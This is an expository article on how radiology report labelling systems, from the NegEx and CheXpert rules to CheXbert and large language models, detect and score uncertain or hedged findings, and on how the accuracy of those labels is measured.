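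Radiologists do not always separate a finding's size from their doubt about its presence, however. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues reviewed 20 of MAPLEZ's errors on edema and found that missed cases seemed to come partly from phrases such as "less likely" and "minimal if any". The second phrase means that any edema is slight and that there may be none. The Bangkok radiologists, too, often hedged about appendicitis when the appendix was only slightly widened. A workable rule is to label "minimal" as true and "minimal if any" as uncertain, so that a finding counts as uncertain only when the radiologist hedges about its presence, not just its size.

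### Combining several mentions into one label

A radiologist may mention pneumonia three times in one report, but the image classifier needs a single label. The CheXpert labeller classifies each mention separately and then applies an order of priority. If any mention is positive, the label is true. If none is positive but at least one is uncertain, the label is uncertain. If every mention is negative, the label is false, and if there are no mentions, it is blank.

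The table shows the labels that three invented reports get under this order and under the reverse order, in which any negative mention takes precedence, followed by any uncertain one.

| Report | Mentions | CheXpert order | Reverse order | Sensible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia in the right lung. Possible pneumonia in the left lung." | positive, uncertain | true | uncertain | true |
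| "Possible pneumonia in the left lung. No pneumonia in the right lung." | uncertain, negative | uncertain | false | uncertain |
| "Possible pneumonia on the front view. No pneumonia on the side view." | uncertain, negative | uncertain | false | probably false |

CheXpert's order of priority suits findings that can occur in more than one place, since a healthy right lung doesn't mean the left one is healthy. It fails when the radiologist raises a possibility and then dismisses it. The last two reports contain the same combination of mentions, so no order of priority could give both sensible labels. A labeller would have to distinguish a report that describes two lungs from one that gives two opinions about the same finding. Irvin's labeller processes only the impression, which probably makes such reversals less common.

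The priority order also narrows what an uncertain label means. The first report contains a hedge about the left lung, but it gets the same label as a report with no hedge. An uncertain label therefore means that the radiologist hedged about the finding at least once and never affirmed it.

The "no finding" label follows a stricter rule. The labeller marks it true only if no pathology is true or uncertain, so a single "possible pneumonia" stops an otherwise clear examination from counting as normal, just as a definite pneumonia would.

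In MAPLEZ, a language model reads the whole report and weighs the mentions, but Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues still needed an order of priority to combine related findings. Their "lung opacity" label covers atelectasis, consolidation, pneumonia, edema and lung lesions, as well as anything described simply as an opacity. "Present" comes first, then "uncertain", then "stable". "Absent" comes next if the radiologist denied lung opacity itself, but last, below "not mentioned", if the radiologist denied only one of the narrower conditions. If the only relevant statement in a report is "no pneumonia", lung opacity is therefore labelled "not mentioned", which seems right because a lung without pneumonia can still contain a tumour.

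### The same choice in hospital billing

Hospital administrators also have to deal with diagnoses described as "probable" or "suspected". In the United States, coders translate doctors' diagnoses into codes from the ICD-10-CM classification, which has no general way to mark a diagnosis as possible. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the National Center for Health Statistics, publish the rules in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). The current edition took effect on 1 October 2026.

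If a hospital inpatient's diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "suspected", "possible" or "still to be ruled out", coders record the condition "as if it existed or was established". For outpatients, they must record only what is certain, such as symptoms or abnormal test results. If a doctor concludes that a patient with a cough and a fever has "probable pneumonia", the coder enters pneumonia for an inpatient but cough and fever for an outpatient.

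A single hospital stay can produce both results. According to *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, in the trade publication RACmonitor, the inpatient rule applies only to the hospital's bill, not to professional billing.

CMS and NCHS justify the inpatient rule on the grounds that the tests, further observation and initial treatment for an uncertain diagnosis correspond most closely to those for an established one. That is a sensible basis for paying a hospital, but it has little to do with how often "probable pneumonia" turns out to be pneumonia. The agencies make an exception for HIV, allowing only confirmed cases to be coded, even for inpatients. They also list "consistent with" as an uncertain term, although it means more than 90% certainty on the Memorial Sloan Kettering scale.

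These coding rules would affect any study that used diagnosis codes as its reference standard. The same "probable pneumonia" would count as present in an inpatient and absent in an outpatient. An inpatient diagnosed with "either A or B" would count as having both conditions, because coders treat each as if the doctor had confirmed it. However, the rules apply to the treating doctor's conclusions, so a hedge in an X-ray report does not by itself lead to an inpatient code.

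The agencies are more explicit than most designers of radiology schemes on two questions. They state that borderline conditions are not uncertain diagnoses, and coders record them as confirmed in both settings unless the classification has a specific entry, as it does for borderline diabetes. They also separate a doctor's doubt from an unclear record. For each inpatient diagnosis, coders state whether the patient already had the condition on admission, using W if the doctor cannot determine this clinically and U if the documentation is insufficient. The labels "uncertain" and "stable" in MAPLEZ differ in much the same way. Unlike a labeller, though, coders can ask the doctor, and CMS and NCHS encourage them to do so before using U.

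### Is a third value worth having?

The main argument for an uncertain label is that researchers can convert it to true or false later, in whichever way suits the finding, but cannot recover the uncertain cases from true and false labels alone. Irvin's group could compare several ways of treating uncertain cases on the same images only because their labeller had kept the uncertain labels.

A common objection is that annotators apply the "uncertain" label inconsistently. The radiologists who worked with Jiang and colleagues reported that cautious radiologists tend to choose "uncertain" where others choose "positive", even when the evidence suggests that the finding is likely present. Three radiologists then labelled 13 findings in each of 100 reports. After the labels were merged into positive, negative and unclear, all three radiologists chose different labels in 32 of the 1,300 cases. That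 is only 2.5%, but it counts only complete disagreement and leaves out cases in which two radiologists agreed and the third did not.

Written guidelines do not settle what counts as uncertain. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, a radiologist used CheXpert's guidelines to label 687 Boston reports, and marked "enlarged cardiomediastinum" (a widening of the central part of the chest, which contains the heart) as uncertain in one report. The automated CheXpert labeller marked it as uncertain in about 28. Many of these may be labeller errors, but the same gap would appear if the labeller counted "cardiac contours are stable" as uncertain and the radiologist took it to mean normal.

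Annotators do apply the uncertain label inconsistently, but removing it would not solve the problem. Suppose a cautious annotator labels "possible pneumonia" uncertain and a confident one labels it true. If only true and false were available, the cautious annotator would label it false. The disagreement would then be larger, and nobody could find the affected cases afterwards.

A stronger objection is that one uncertain value merges unlike cases. CheXpert has 6,597 examinations labelled uncertain for cardiomegaly, but the label does not show whether the radiologist doubted that the heart was enlarged or only described it as stable. Any rule that a developer applies to these labels treats both groups alike. This is an argument for more values, since a dataset can store "stable", "likely present" and a flag for explicit mentions, and its users can merge them as needed. However, some classes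 then become very small, and annotators have more boundaries to disagree about. Jiang and colleagues compared labellers, not schemes, so it is still unclear whether radiologists are more consistent with five values than with three.

If a dataset's designers discard the distinction, someone with the original reports can restore it. Wang's group published only 1s and 0s for the chest X-ray dataset of the US National Institutes of Health. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who work at the institutes, later ran MAPLEZ on the reports behind that dataset and released the new labels.

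## How do programs detect a hedged finding?

A labeller must recognise the wording that its scheme counts as uncertain. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" is a useful test because "cannot" and "exclude" are both negative. CheXpert's scheme labels the phrase "uncertain". A program that recognises only "exclude" will output "false", and one that recognises neither word will probably output "true". Developers have tried lists of phrases, grammatical rules, neural networks trained on labelled reports and, most recently, large language models.

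### Trigger phrases

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a program meant to find denials rather than hedges. Doctors write in their notes that a patient does not have a fever, for example, but hospital databases seldom record this.

NegEx starts from a sentence in which another program has already marked the findings. It searches for a trigger phrase, such as "no" or "denies", up to five words before a finding, or one such as "is ruled out" up to five words after it. NegEx labels the finding as negated if it finds a trigger in that range, and as affirmed otherwise. It uses two other lists to avoid some mistakes. Pseudo-triggers such as "no increase" contain a trigger but do not negate the finding. Termination terms such as "but" limit the words a trigger applies to, so in "She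 denies headache but complains of dizziness" NegEx negates only the headache.

The original NegEx has only two outputs, negated and affirmed, so it cannot label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" correctly. It negates pneumothorax if its list of phrases contains "exclude", and affirms it if nothing matches. According to the project page, *negex*, a later version can also return "possible". That version returns no value for a finding it takes to be present, so a finding whose hedge is missing from the list still looks definite.

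Such lists have to include every variant of a phrase. *clever base terminology*, another project's word list that includes NegEx phrases, has separate entries for "can rule him out for", "can rule her out for" and "can rule the patient out for". But its only NegEx entries beginning with "cannot" are "cannot be" and "cannot see".

Most denials use one of a few phrases. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), much the same group ran the algorithm on 42,160 reports of ten types, and seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations. Hedging is probably more varied, since even radiologists at one hospital prefer different phrases for the same level of certainty.

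*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx to detect whether a condition is historical, hypothetical or someone else's. It also dropped the five-word limit and let a trigger apply up to the end of the sentence. Under the old limit, "clear" did not reach "effusion" in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". But with the longer reach, a trigger can apply to too much. In the invented sentence "Possible consolidation at the left base and a large effusion", "possible" would make the effusion uncertain as well, although the radiologist has no doubt about it.

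The 2007 version of ConText still had only two values for negation, affirmed and negated. It marked the fever in "patient does not know if she has a fever" as negated, although the sentence leaves open whether she has one. Later versions added a middle value. The documentation of ClarityNLP, a clinical text toolkit, lists affirmed, negated and possible, and *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* mentions a version that judges certainty in reports on pulmonary embolism. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) describes ConText as widely adopted and finds no clear evidence that statistical methods do better.

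### Rules over a grammatical parse

*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses grammar to decide what a phrase refers to, which is less crude than counting words. The program first parses the sentence into a graph that links each word to the words that depend on it. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", the graph links "effusion" to "clear" through "of", however many words stand between them. One rule marks any finding with that link to "clear" as negative. Another matches "Definite infiltrate is not excluded" by requiring that both the finding and "not" depend on "exclude".

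Developers can trace an output to the rule that produced it, so they know which rule to repair if the output is wrong. *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022), a toolkit that includes NegBio, prints the result for "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax". The output marks pneumothorax as negative and gives the number of the matching rule, nn180, and the word it matched, "no".

NegBio has a rule for "not excluded" but may still mislabel the test phrase, "cannot exclude pneumothorax". Peng and colleagues report that their rules missed "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions", and that such double negatives cause the program to miss positive findings. Irvin and colleagues, who compared their own labeller with NegBio, explain that a general rule for "exclude" makes the pneumothorax negative, so NegBio most likely labels the test phrase as false.

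The two groups also disagree about the right output. Peng and colleagues argue that the two negatives cancel out to give a positive finding, while Irvin and colleagues count the phrase as uncertain. Uncertain seems the better label, since many of the doctors in Gunn and colleagues' survey took the phrase to mean a low probability.

Grammatical rules also depend on the parser, which can fail on the long, verbless noun phrases that radiologists often write. Peng and colleagues' parser, for example, could not accurately analyse "No definite pleural effusion seen, no typical findings of pulmonary edema". If the graph is wrong, a good rule can fail to match or can attach the hedge to the wrong finding.

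### Three steps for each mention

The CheXpert labeller uses the same kind of parse. Irvin and colleagues replaced the general-purpose software that NegBio used to find mentions with a list of phrases that radiologists compiled by hand. They also added rules and, most importantly for hedges, changed the order in which the rules apply.

For each mention of a finding, the labeller tries one set of uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then a second set of uncertainty rules. It stops at the first match. If no rule matches, it labels the mention positive.

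| Wording | Uncertainty rules | Negation rules | Further uncertainty rules | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot exclude pneumothorax" | match | not reached | not reached | uncertain |
| "no pneumothorax" | no match | match | not reached | false |
| "moderate pneumothorax" | no match | no match | no match | true |
| "consolidation cannot be entirely excluded" | no match | no match | no match | true (an error) |

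The order of the rules matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" matches two of them. The negation rule for "exclude" is right for a report that excludes a pneumothorax, but it also matches the "exclude pneumothorax" in this phrase. If the labeller applied the negation rule first, it would output false and never reach the rule for "cannot exclude". Applying the "cannot exclude" rule first prevents this error.

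Moving every uncertainty rule to the front would cause new errors. For example, a rule might treat "suggest" as a hedge, but "no evidence to suggest pneumonia" denies pneumonia. That rule therefore belongs in the last step, after the negation rules. The labeller does not always get such cases right. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the labeller marked edema as uncertain in a report with "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema or pneumonia".

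The last row of the table is also from Smit and colleagues. The radiologist used nearly the same hedge as in the first row, but in the passive and with "entirely" added, and no rule matched it. The labeller also missed hedges such as "could well reflect regions of consolidation" and "may represent air space pulmonary edema versus infection". In each case it labelled the finding true, because positive is the default. Hedges that the rules fail to recognise therefore add false positives to the training labels. The uncertain-as-negative rule would not remove them, because it changes only findings labelled uncertain.

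For the same reason, the labeller marks a finding as positive when it fails to detect an unfamiliar denial. For example, it marked a fracture as positive in a report with "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". When the name of a finding is unfamiliar, the labeller leaves the label blank. It left cardiomegaly blank for a "mildly enlarged heart" because its list of mentions did not include that wording.

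Labellers can also make mistakes when the radiologist is sure of a finding but not of its cause. The labels for the Boston report quoted earlier distinguished the two. But Smit and colleagues found that the CheXpert labeller had marked the opacities themselves as uncertain in a report of "new bibasilar opacities, which given the clinical history are suspicious for aspiration". Grammatically, "suspicious" does describe the opacities, but a reader knows that the radiologist has seen them and only suspects that inhaled material is the cause.

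Developers who want to use such rules in another language have to rebuild the phrase lists. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) combined the CheXpert labeller with NegEx. They machine-translated NegEx's triggers for negation and uncertainty into Portuguese, and three radiologists reviewed the translations and added radiology phrases. The published dataset has only 38 uncertain labels for its 40,967 images. Radiologists at that hospital write standardised reports, which may contain few hedges, but the count would also be low if the lists missed many Portuguese hedges.

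### A neural network trained on rules and then on experts

Smit and colleagues wanted a labeller that did not need a rule for every phrase. A neural network can learn from reports that radiologists have labelled, but the team had only 1,000 of those, so they trained their model, CheXbert, on two sources in turn.

CheXbert is based on BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. BERT converts the whole report into a list of numbers. Fourteen small output layers, one for each CheXpert finding, use those numbers to score the possible labels. Thirteen of the layers choose among positive, negative, uncertain and blank, while the layer for "no finding" has only positive and blank.

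Smit and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce the CheXpert labeller's output on 190,460 reports, then trained it further on a small set of reports that radiologists had labelled. To enlarge this set, they machine-translated each report into German and back, which gave a second version with different wording and the same labels. A physician who checked 100 of the translated reports found a major change or loss of meaning in 14. If a translation dropped a "possible", the report would keep an uncertain label that its text no longer justified.

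CheXbert labels "cannot exclude pneumothorax" without using a rule. Its output layer for pneumothorax scores four values, and CheXbert picks the one with the highest score. Smit and colleagues do not discuss that exact phrase, but their results for a similar one are encouraging. A version trained only on the rule-based labels correctly labelled "consolidation cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain, although the rules had labelled it true. It had probably learned from thousands of similar reports that "exclude" together with a negative word goes with the uncertain label.

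The same looseness produced errors that the rules did not make. That version labelled "mild cardiomegaly" uncertain. It also labelled edema uncertain in "consistent with acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", probably because of the "and/or", although the radiologist left open only how long the edema had been there. The network also repeated some of the rule-based labeller's omissions. For example, the rule-based labeller's list of support devices did not include a jugular introducer, a tube in a neck vein, and the network left it blank too.

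Training on the radiologists' labels corrected many of these faults. The final CheXbert labelled the opacities "suspicious for aspiration" as positive, and edema as negative in "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema". On 687 Boston reports, the version trained on rule-based labels got a net 16 more uncertain labels right than the CheXpert labeller, and the final version got a net 46 more than the CheXpert labeller. The radiologists' labels don't account for all of that gain, because the final version also started from a BERT model trained on biomedical text.

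Rare hedges are likely to remain a weakness. Smit and colleagues used 750 expert-labelled reports for training and kept another 250 for checking progress. Uncertain labels for fracture, for example, are so rare in the CheXpert data that, at the same rate, those 750 reports would include about two. With so few examples, a network may learn to give uncertain fractures one of the more common labels instead. Its mistakes are also harder to fix than NegBio's, because they can't be traced to a numbered rule.

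### Asking a large language model

A developer can describe the labelling task to a large language model in ordinary words. The simplest prompt is a template that lists the findings and the allowed values, and the model fills in one value for each finding. It can mark a finding as uncertain only if the template includes that value. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues reviewed earlier language-model labellers in 2024, they found that all but two were limited to present or absent. One group they discuss used GPT-4 to mark findings as present or absent in 50,000 Boston reports, then trained a smaller network on the results. This is CheXbert's method with a language model in place of the rules and no uncertain label.

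If the template allows only true or false, a model has to label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as one or the other. It would output false if it treated the phrase as a low probability and true if it applied Peng's reading, but neither label would show that the radiologist had hedged.

More recent labellers differ on this point:

| Labeller | Language model | Reports | Uncertain output? |
|---|---|---|---|
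| MAPLEZ (2024) | SOLAR-0-70b | chest X-rays | yes, with a separate value for "stable" |
| Abdullah and Kim (2025) | Qwen1.5-0.5B | chest X-rays | yes |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | several, including Llama-3.1-70B | chest X-rays | yes, called "unclear" |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o | X-rays of collarbones, elbows and thumbs | yes |
| Yamagishi (2026) | GPT-5.4 | chest CT | no |

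The newest model in the table is the only one that does not label findings as uncertain. Much weaker models can do so, so this was a choice about the task rather than a limit of the model.

Abdullah and Kim fine-tuned a small model, with about 464 million parameters, rather than relying on a prompt alone. Each training example contained an instruction, a report and the correct values. The model's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of CheXbert, which was then five years old. They argue that a language model has an advantage with long reports, because theirs accepts 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and CheXbert only 512. This advantage is probably small for chest X-rays. Smit and colleagues found that only 3 of 190,460 summary sections exceeded CheXbert's limit, although full reports are longer.

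MAPLEZ, the labeller that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues built, replaces the template with a decision tree of short questions. They had found that the model answered more precisely when asked about one finding at a time. Each prompt contains the report and one question, usually yes-or-no, and the answer determines the next question. The table paraphrases the questions about presence and gives the answers a careful reader might choose for "cannot exclude pneumothorax".

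| Question | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|
| Did the radiologist observe possible evidence of pneumothorax? | debatable |
| Did the radiologist describe it as stable or unchanged? | no |
| Might pneumothorax be present? | yes |
| Did the radiologist describe this aspect as normal? | no |
| Did the radiologist state that there is no evidence of it? | no |

Asking a model separately whether a finding might be present and whether the radiologist denied it lets the model express a hedge without choosing the word "uncertain". The first question is hard even for a person, because a radiologist who cannot exclude a pneumothorax may not have seen any sign of one.

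In a separate prompt, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues ask the model how likely, as a percentage, another radiologist would be to see the finding in the same image. They include a list of hedging words, telling the model that radiologists may express doubt with "or", "possibly" or "can't exclude". The list resembles NegEx's triggers, but the model does not have to find an exact match, so the examples can also help it with hedges that are not on the list.

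Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also took synonyms for each finding from the rules of CheXpert, an older labeller, and added them to the prompts, so the model is asked about "cardiomegaly (enlarged cardiac/heart contours)", for example. The synonyms improved the labels, probably because the model had to answer briefly, without space to work out that two terms meant the same thing.

The researchers kept the model's answers short to save computing time. The Boston dataset has 227,827 reports. With 13 findings per report, that makes nearly three million combinations, most of which need several questions. Letting the model reason at length before each answer was impractical in 2023, when they designed the system. They suggest that such reasoning, or a more powerful model, might fix some of the remaining errors.

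Some of those errors involve hedges. The missed cases of edema mentioned earlier suggest that the model treated weak hedges such as "less likely" as denials. It also reported edema as present when the text mentioned only a "patient history of edema" or its "interval resolution". ConText's developers had tried to capture this sort of context with trigger phrases. A yes-or-no question can make such errors more likely, because a model that rates "no" as only slightly more probable than "yes" gives the same answer as one that rates "no" as certain.

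It is unclear how well these prompts would work with newer models. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tuned them for one model on 100 reports and did not test them on other models. They expect the choice of prompt to matter less as models improve, but a prompt for a better model would still have to specify whether "cannot exclude" counts as uncertain, because that depends on the labelling scheme.

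## How accurate are uncertain labels, and against what truth?

Uncertain labels are usually rare, so a labeller can miss all of them and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose radiologists check 10,000 labels and decide that 100 should be uncertain. A labeller that never outputs "uncertain" but gets everything else right has 99% accuracy but zero recall for uncertain labels. The problem would show up only in the precision and recall for the uncertain class.

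*Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* tested several programs on 35 reports, of which 23 were definitely negative for a lung clot, 6 probable and 6 definitely positive. One program, a fine-tuned version of the biomedical language model BioBERT, had an accuracy of 0.66 and an average recall of 0.33 across the three classes. Calling every report definitely negative would give the same two figures.

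An F1 score averaged over the classes may not show how accurate the uncertain labels are. Smit and colleagues calculated F1 for the positive, negative and uncertain labels of each finding, then averaged the three, weighting each by how common the label was. An uncertain class with two or three cases hardly affects such a score. On 687 Boston reports, their neural labeller, CheXbert, scored 0.798, and the rule-based CheXpert labeller scored 0.743.

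Abdullah and Kim used the same reports and describe the same calculation, but give CheXbert an overall F1 of 0.905. Leaving out the uncertain class lowered it to 0.873, which is odd because uncertain labels are normally the hardest to get right. Perhaps they also counted every label that was correctly not marked uncertain as a success, which is easy to achieve when few labels are uncertain. Whatever the reason, an overall F1 is a poor guide to how well a labeller handles hedges.

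### Scores for each class

Irvin and colleagues tested the CheXpert labeller against two radiologists' labels for 1,000 reports from patients outside the development data. The radiologists first agreed on conventions, then worked independently and settled their differences by discussion. Averaged over the findings, the labeller's F1 was 0.948 for detecting mentions of a finding, 0.899 for denials and 0.770 for hedges. If precision and recall were about equal for hedges, nearly a quarter of the uncertain labels were wrong and the labeller missed nearly a quarter of the hedged findings.

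Reis and colleagues tested their Portuguese version of the labeller on 1,000 reports from São Paulo. The table shows the F1 for uncertain labels in both tests and the scores of the older NegBio program on the Stanford reports.

| Finding | NegBio, Stanford | CheXpert labeller, Stanford | BRAX labeller, São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.661 | 0.936 | 0.333 |
| Consolidation | 0.438 | 0.924 | no score |
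| Pneumonia | 0.250 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
| Edema | 0.535 | 0.796 | 0.889 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.167 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.211 | 0.727 | 0.907 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.553 | 0.707 | 0.308 |
| Lung opacity | no score | 0.286 | 0.200 |

NegBio does much worse than the CheXpert labeller, but the comparison somewhat favoured CheXpert. Irvin's group wrote the CheXpert rules for reports from the same hospital as the test reports, and the radiologists' conventions matched the CheXpert scheme. NegBio's developers also counted "not excluded" as positive, so some of its errors here may reflect a difference in labelling schemes.

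The CheXpert labeller identifies hedges best for atelectasis and consolidation, which are also the findings that Stanford's radiologists hedge about most. So when Irvin and colleagues pooled all the labels instead of averaging over findings, the F1 for hedges rose from 0.770 to 0.848. The pooled figure is the better guide to a typical uncertain label in the dataset. For someone who only wants to detect pleural effusions, the F1 for that finding, 0.707, is more relevant.

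Lung opacity has the lowest score at Stanford and one of the lowest in São Paulo, probably because the labeller marks an opacity as uncertain when the report hedges only about its cause. The São Paulo figures fit this explanation. Recall for uncertain opacities was 0.667 but precision was only 0.118, so most of the labeller's "uncertain" labels for opacity were wrong. For pleural effusion it made the opposite mistake, missing four out of five hedges (precision 0.667, recall 0.200).

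Many of these scores depend on very few reports. A labeller would get a recall of 0.200 and a precision of 0.667 by finding 2 of 10 hedged effusions and raising one false alarm. The perfect score for pneumothorax could come from a single report. The São Paulo radiologists also seem to have corrected the program's labels rather than labelling the reports from scratch, which would tend to raise the program's scores.

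The labeller's recall for uncertain cardiomegaly was 0.975, which requires at least 40 hedged cases (39 found out of 40) among the 1,000 test reports. Yet none of the 40,967 images in the published BRAX dataset has an uncertain label for cardiomegaly. Either the test reports were very unusual, or the published labels came from a different version of the program or were converted later. A good validation score therefore does not guarantee that the files a developer downloads contain the uncertain labels.

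The most useful evidence on CheXbert compares it with a radiologist. Two radiologists had labelled the 687 Boston reports, and Smit and colleagues used one's labels as the reference for scoring both CheXbert and the other radiologist. CheXbert got a net 118 more labels right than the second radiologist, out of about 9,600, but 3 fewer uncertain ones, so the two matched the first radiologist about equally well on uncertain labels. This comparison counts only correct labels, so it does not show which of them raised more false alarms. The second radiologist had a slightly higher F1 than CheXbert, 0.805 against 0.798, despite getting fewer labels right. Part of CheXbert's lead in correct labels came from blanks, which do not have their own F1 in this measure.

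More recent language models still label uncertain findings less accurately than present or absent ones. In the RadAnnotate study, Shetty and colleagues trained separate classifiers on expert-labelled reports, with F1 scores of 0.96 for absent observations, 0.86 for present ones and 0.75 for uncertain ones. The 0.75 is probably too high, because they tested each classifier only on sentences that contained its kind of observation, so the one for hedges had few chances to flag a hedge where there was none. Recall for hedges matters just as much for a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, which Kreutzer and colleagues used on limb X-rays.

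### How well annotators agree

A labeller's score also depends on how consistently people apply the reference labels. In the lung-clot study, three radiologists classified each report by certainty, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.84. The two radiologists in San Francisco, who judged only whether a report contained a hedge, had a much lower kappa of 0.67. The lung-clot radiologists were considering one disease and had refined their written guidelines over several rounds, whereas the San Francisco pair had almost no instructions. But the 0.84 covers all the classes, and most of the reports were definite negatives, which are easy to agree on.

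Annotators can also agree closely when they have no uncertain option. Wood and colleagues had three neuroradiologists mark seven kinds of abnormality as present or absent in 2,000 brain-scan reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 for atrophy (loss of brain tissue) to 0.94 for inflammation of the white matter. They may have agreed least on atrophy because it is a matter of degree, and they had to decide whether the loss was more than normal for the patient's age.

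A physician may also label the same report differently on a second reading. Jo, Park and Sim (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis From Computed Tomography*, had a physician label reports on cancer patients as positive, negative or uncertain, with some reports appearing in two rounds of review. For cancer recurrence, the two labels matched in 96.9% of cases, but the F1 averaged over the three classes was only 0.73. Most of the repeated reports were probably clear positives, so a few changed labels in the rarer classes hardly affected the percentage.

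Asking experts for finer judgements does not seem to solve this. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* describes experts' direct ratings of hedging phrases as inconsistent and therefore unreliable. It instead uses language models to compare pairs of hedged sentences and estimate a probability for each sentence.

### Text classifiers with an uncertain class

Some programs classify whole reports by how certain the radiologist is about one question. The lung-clot team's own program, PECertainty, is a fairly small language model that learns by comparing pairs of reports from the same class and from different classes. It labels each report definitely negative, probable or definitely positive. On the 35 test reports, it had an accuracy of 0.94 and an average F1 of 0.92. But only six of those reports were probable, so one more mistake on them would lower the recall for that class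 by 17 percentage points.

The team also ran PECertainty on 420 reports from Baystate Medical Center, where annotators had marked 356 as definite and 64 as probable. Its accuracy fell to 0.90, compared with the 0.85 that calling every report definite would have given. PECertainty found only half of the probable reports, and 73% of its probable labels were correct. The annotators at Baystate followed a slightly different guideline, so some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as probable.

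Jo and colleagues used a much larger set of 288,076 CT reports on patients who had had cancer surgery at a hospital in Seoul. Their classifier gives each report one label for recurrence and one for metastasis (spread to other organs). It labelled 1.4% of reports uncertain for recurrence and 6.9% for metastasis. A physician reviewed 300 reports for each question, 100 from each class, and agreed with 97.3% of the recurrence labels and 95.0% of the metastasis labels. Hand-written rules reached only 68% and 67%.

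A balanced sample works well for checking the classifier's uncertain labels but is unlikely to reveal many of the hedges it misses. The classifier labelled 278,350 reports negative for recurrence. If 1% of those contained a hedge, it would have missed about 2,800 hedged reports, compared with the 4,007 it labelled uncertain. A sample of 100 negatives would include only about one missed hedge.

Some hedges may never have reached the classifier. Jo and colleagues first set aside as negative every report that did not contain "recur" or "metas". When they audited 300 of these, they found no definite recurrence or metastasis, but two or three had ambiguous wording such as "viable tumor". That is close to 1%, not far below the 1.4% that the classifier labelled uncertain for recurrence.

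The Seoul study also shows how much accuracy depends on the mix of test reports. The hand-written rules classified recurrence correctly in 52% of the reports that the physician had reviewed. When Jo and colleagues added presumed negatives to imitate the hospital's real mix, the same rules classified 89% correctly.

Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, tested the effect of counting hedges as positive. They compared four programs that look for signs of stroke and other brain conditions in Scottish CT reports. One of them, ALARM+, classifies each sentence as present, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Casey and colleagues scored it twice, first counting only "present" as positive and then counting "uncertain" as well. The table gives its F1 for ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery), measured against human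 labels of the same reports.

| Reports | Only "present" counts | "Uncertain" also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Older hospital patients in Fife | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| General population sample, all ages | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| General population sample, under 50 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| General population sample, Glasgow area | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Counting hedges as positive made the most difference for patients under 50. Radiologists used phrases such as "this may be an old infarct" more often in younger people's reports, and the annotators usually marked such strokes as absent. The lower scores therefore reflect the annotators' convention as much as any weakness in detecting hedges. If the annotators had marked possible strokes as present, the scores in the second column might well have been better. Those scores were better in the Glasgow area, where ALARM+ was developed, though Casey and colleagues do not establish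 why. Counting hedges as positive made no difference for atrophy.

### Correct for the report, wrong for the image

All of these scores use the report as the truth. This is the right standard for judging how well a labeller reads the text, but an image classifier has to learn what is in the image, and radiologists leave things out of reports.

Casey and colleagues could measure the difference because an expert had separately examined the Fife patients' brain scans for a study of delirium. The expert found signs of ischaemic stroke in 459 scans, while people reading the reports found them in only 272. About 70% of the additional strokes were old, and a radiologist may not mention an old stroke if an earlier report already describes it or if the referring doctor has asked about something else.

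Measured against the scans, the human report labels had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.66. EdIE-R, a rule-based program, had an F1 of at least 0.93 against the human report labels, but 0.66 against the scans. Labelling the reports more accurately could hardly have improved its score against the scans, because the human labels scored no higher.

Changing the reference standard can reverse the ranking of two programs. Sem-EHR, another of the four, flagged many strokes that the human annotators did not accept, and scored 0.74 on the Fife reports, below EdIE-R. It also scored 0.74 against the scans, but there it was well ahead of EdIE-R. The scans showed far more strokes than the reports did, which favoured a program that flagged too many by the standard of the reports.

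Counting hedges as positive made almost no difference to ALARM+ when its labels were compared with the scans. Recall rose from 0.57 to 0.59, precision fell from 0.85 to 0.84, and F1 went from 0.68 to 0.69. Casey and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that recall fell by 18%, but counting more reports as positive can't lower recall, so the figures above, which come from their table, are more plausible.

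The choice of reference standard matters more for some findings than for others. Wood and colleagues tested their brain-scan labeller against both the radiology reports and the images. For acute stroke, its AUC was 0.989 against the reports and 0.980 against the images. For vascular abnormalities such as aneurysms, the AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.883. The neuroradiologists had agreed very well on which reports described a vascular abnormality, with a kappa of 0.91, so high agreement about reports does not mean that the labels match the images. The vascular category includes tiny old bleeds, which are among the minor abnormalities that neuroradiologists often leave out of their reports.

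The best comparison for chest X-rays is in *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which uses the 500 examinations in the CheXpert test set. One radiologist labelled the summary section of each report without seeing the image, and a panel of five labelled the images without seeing the report. Even with every uncertain report label resolved in the most favourable way, the average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.43.

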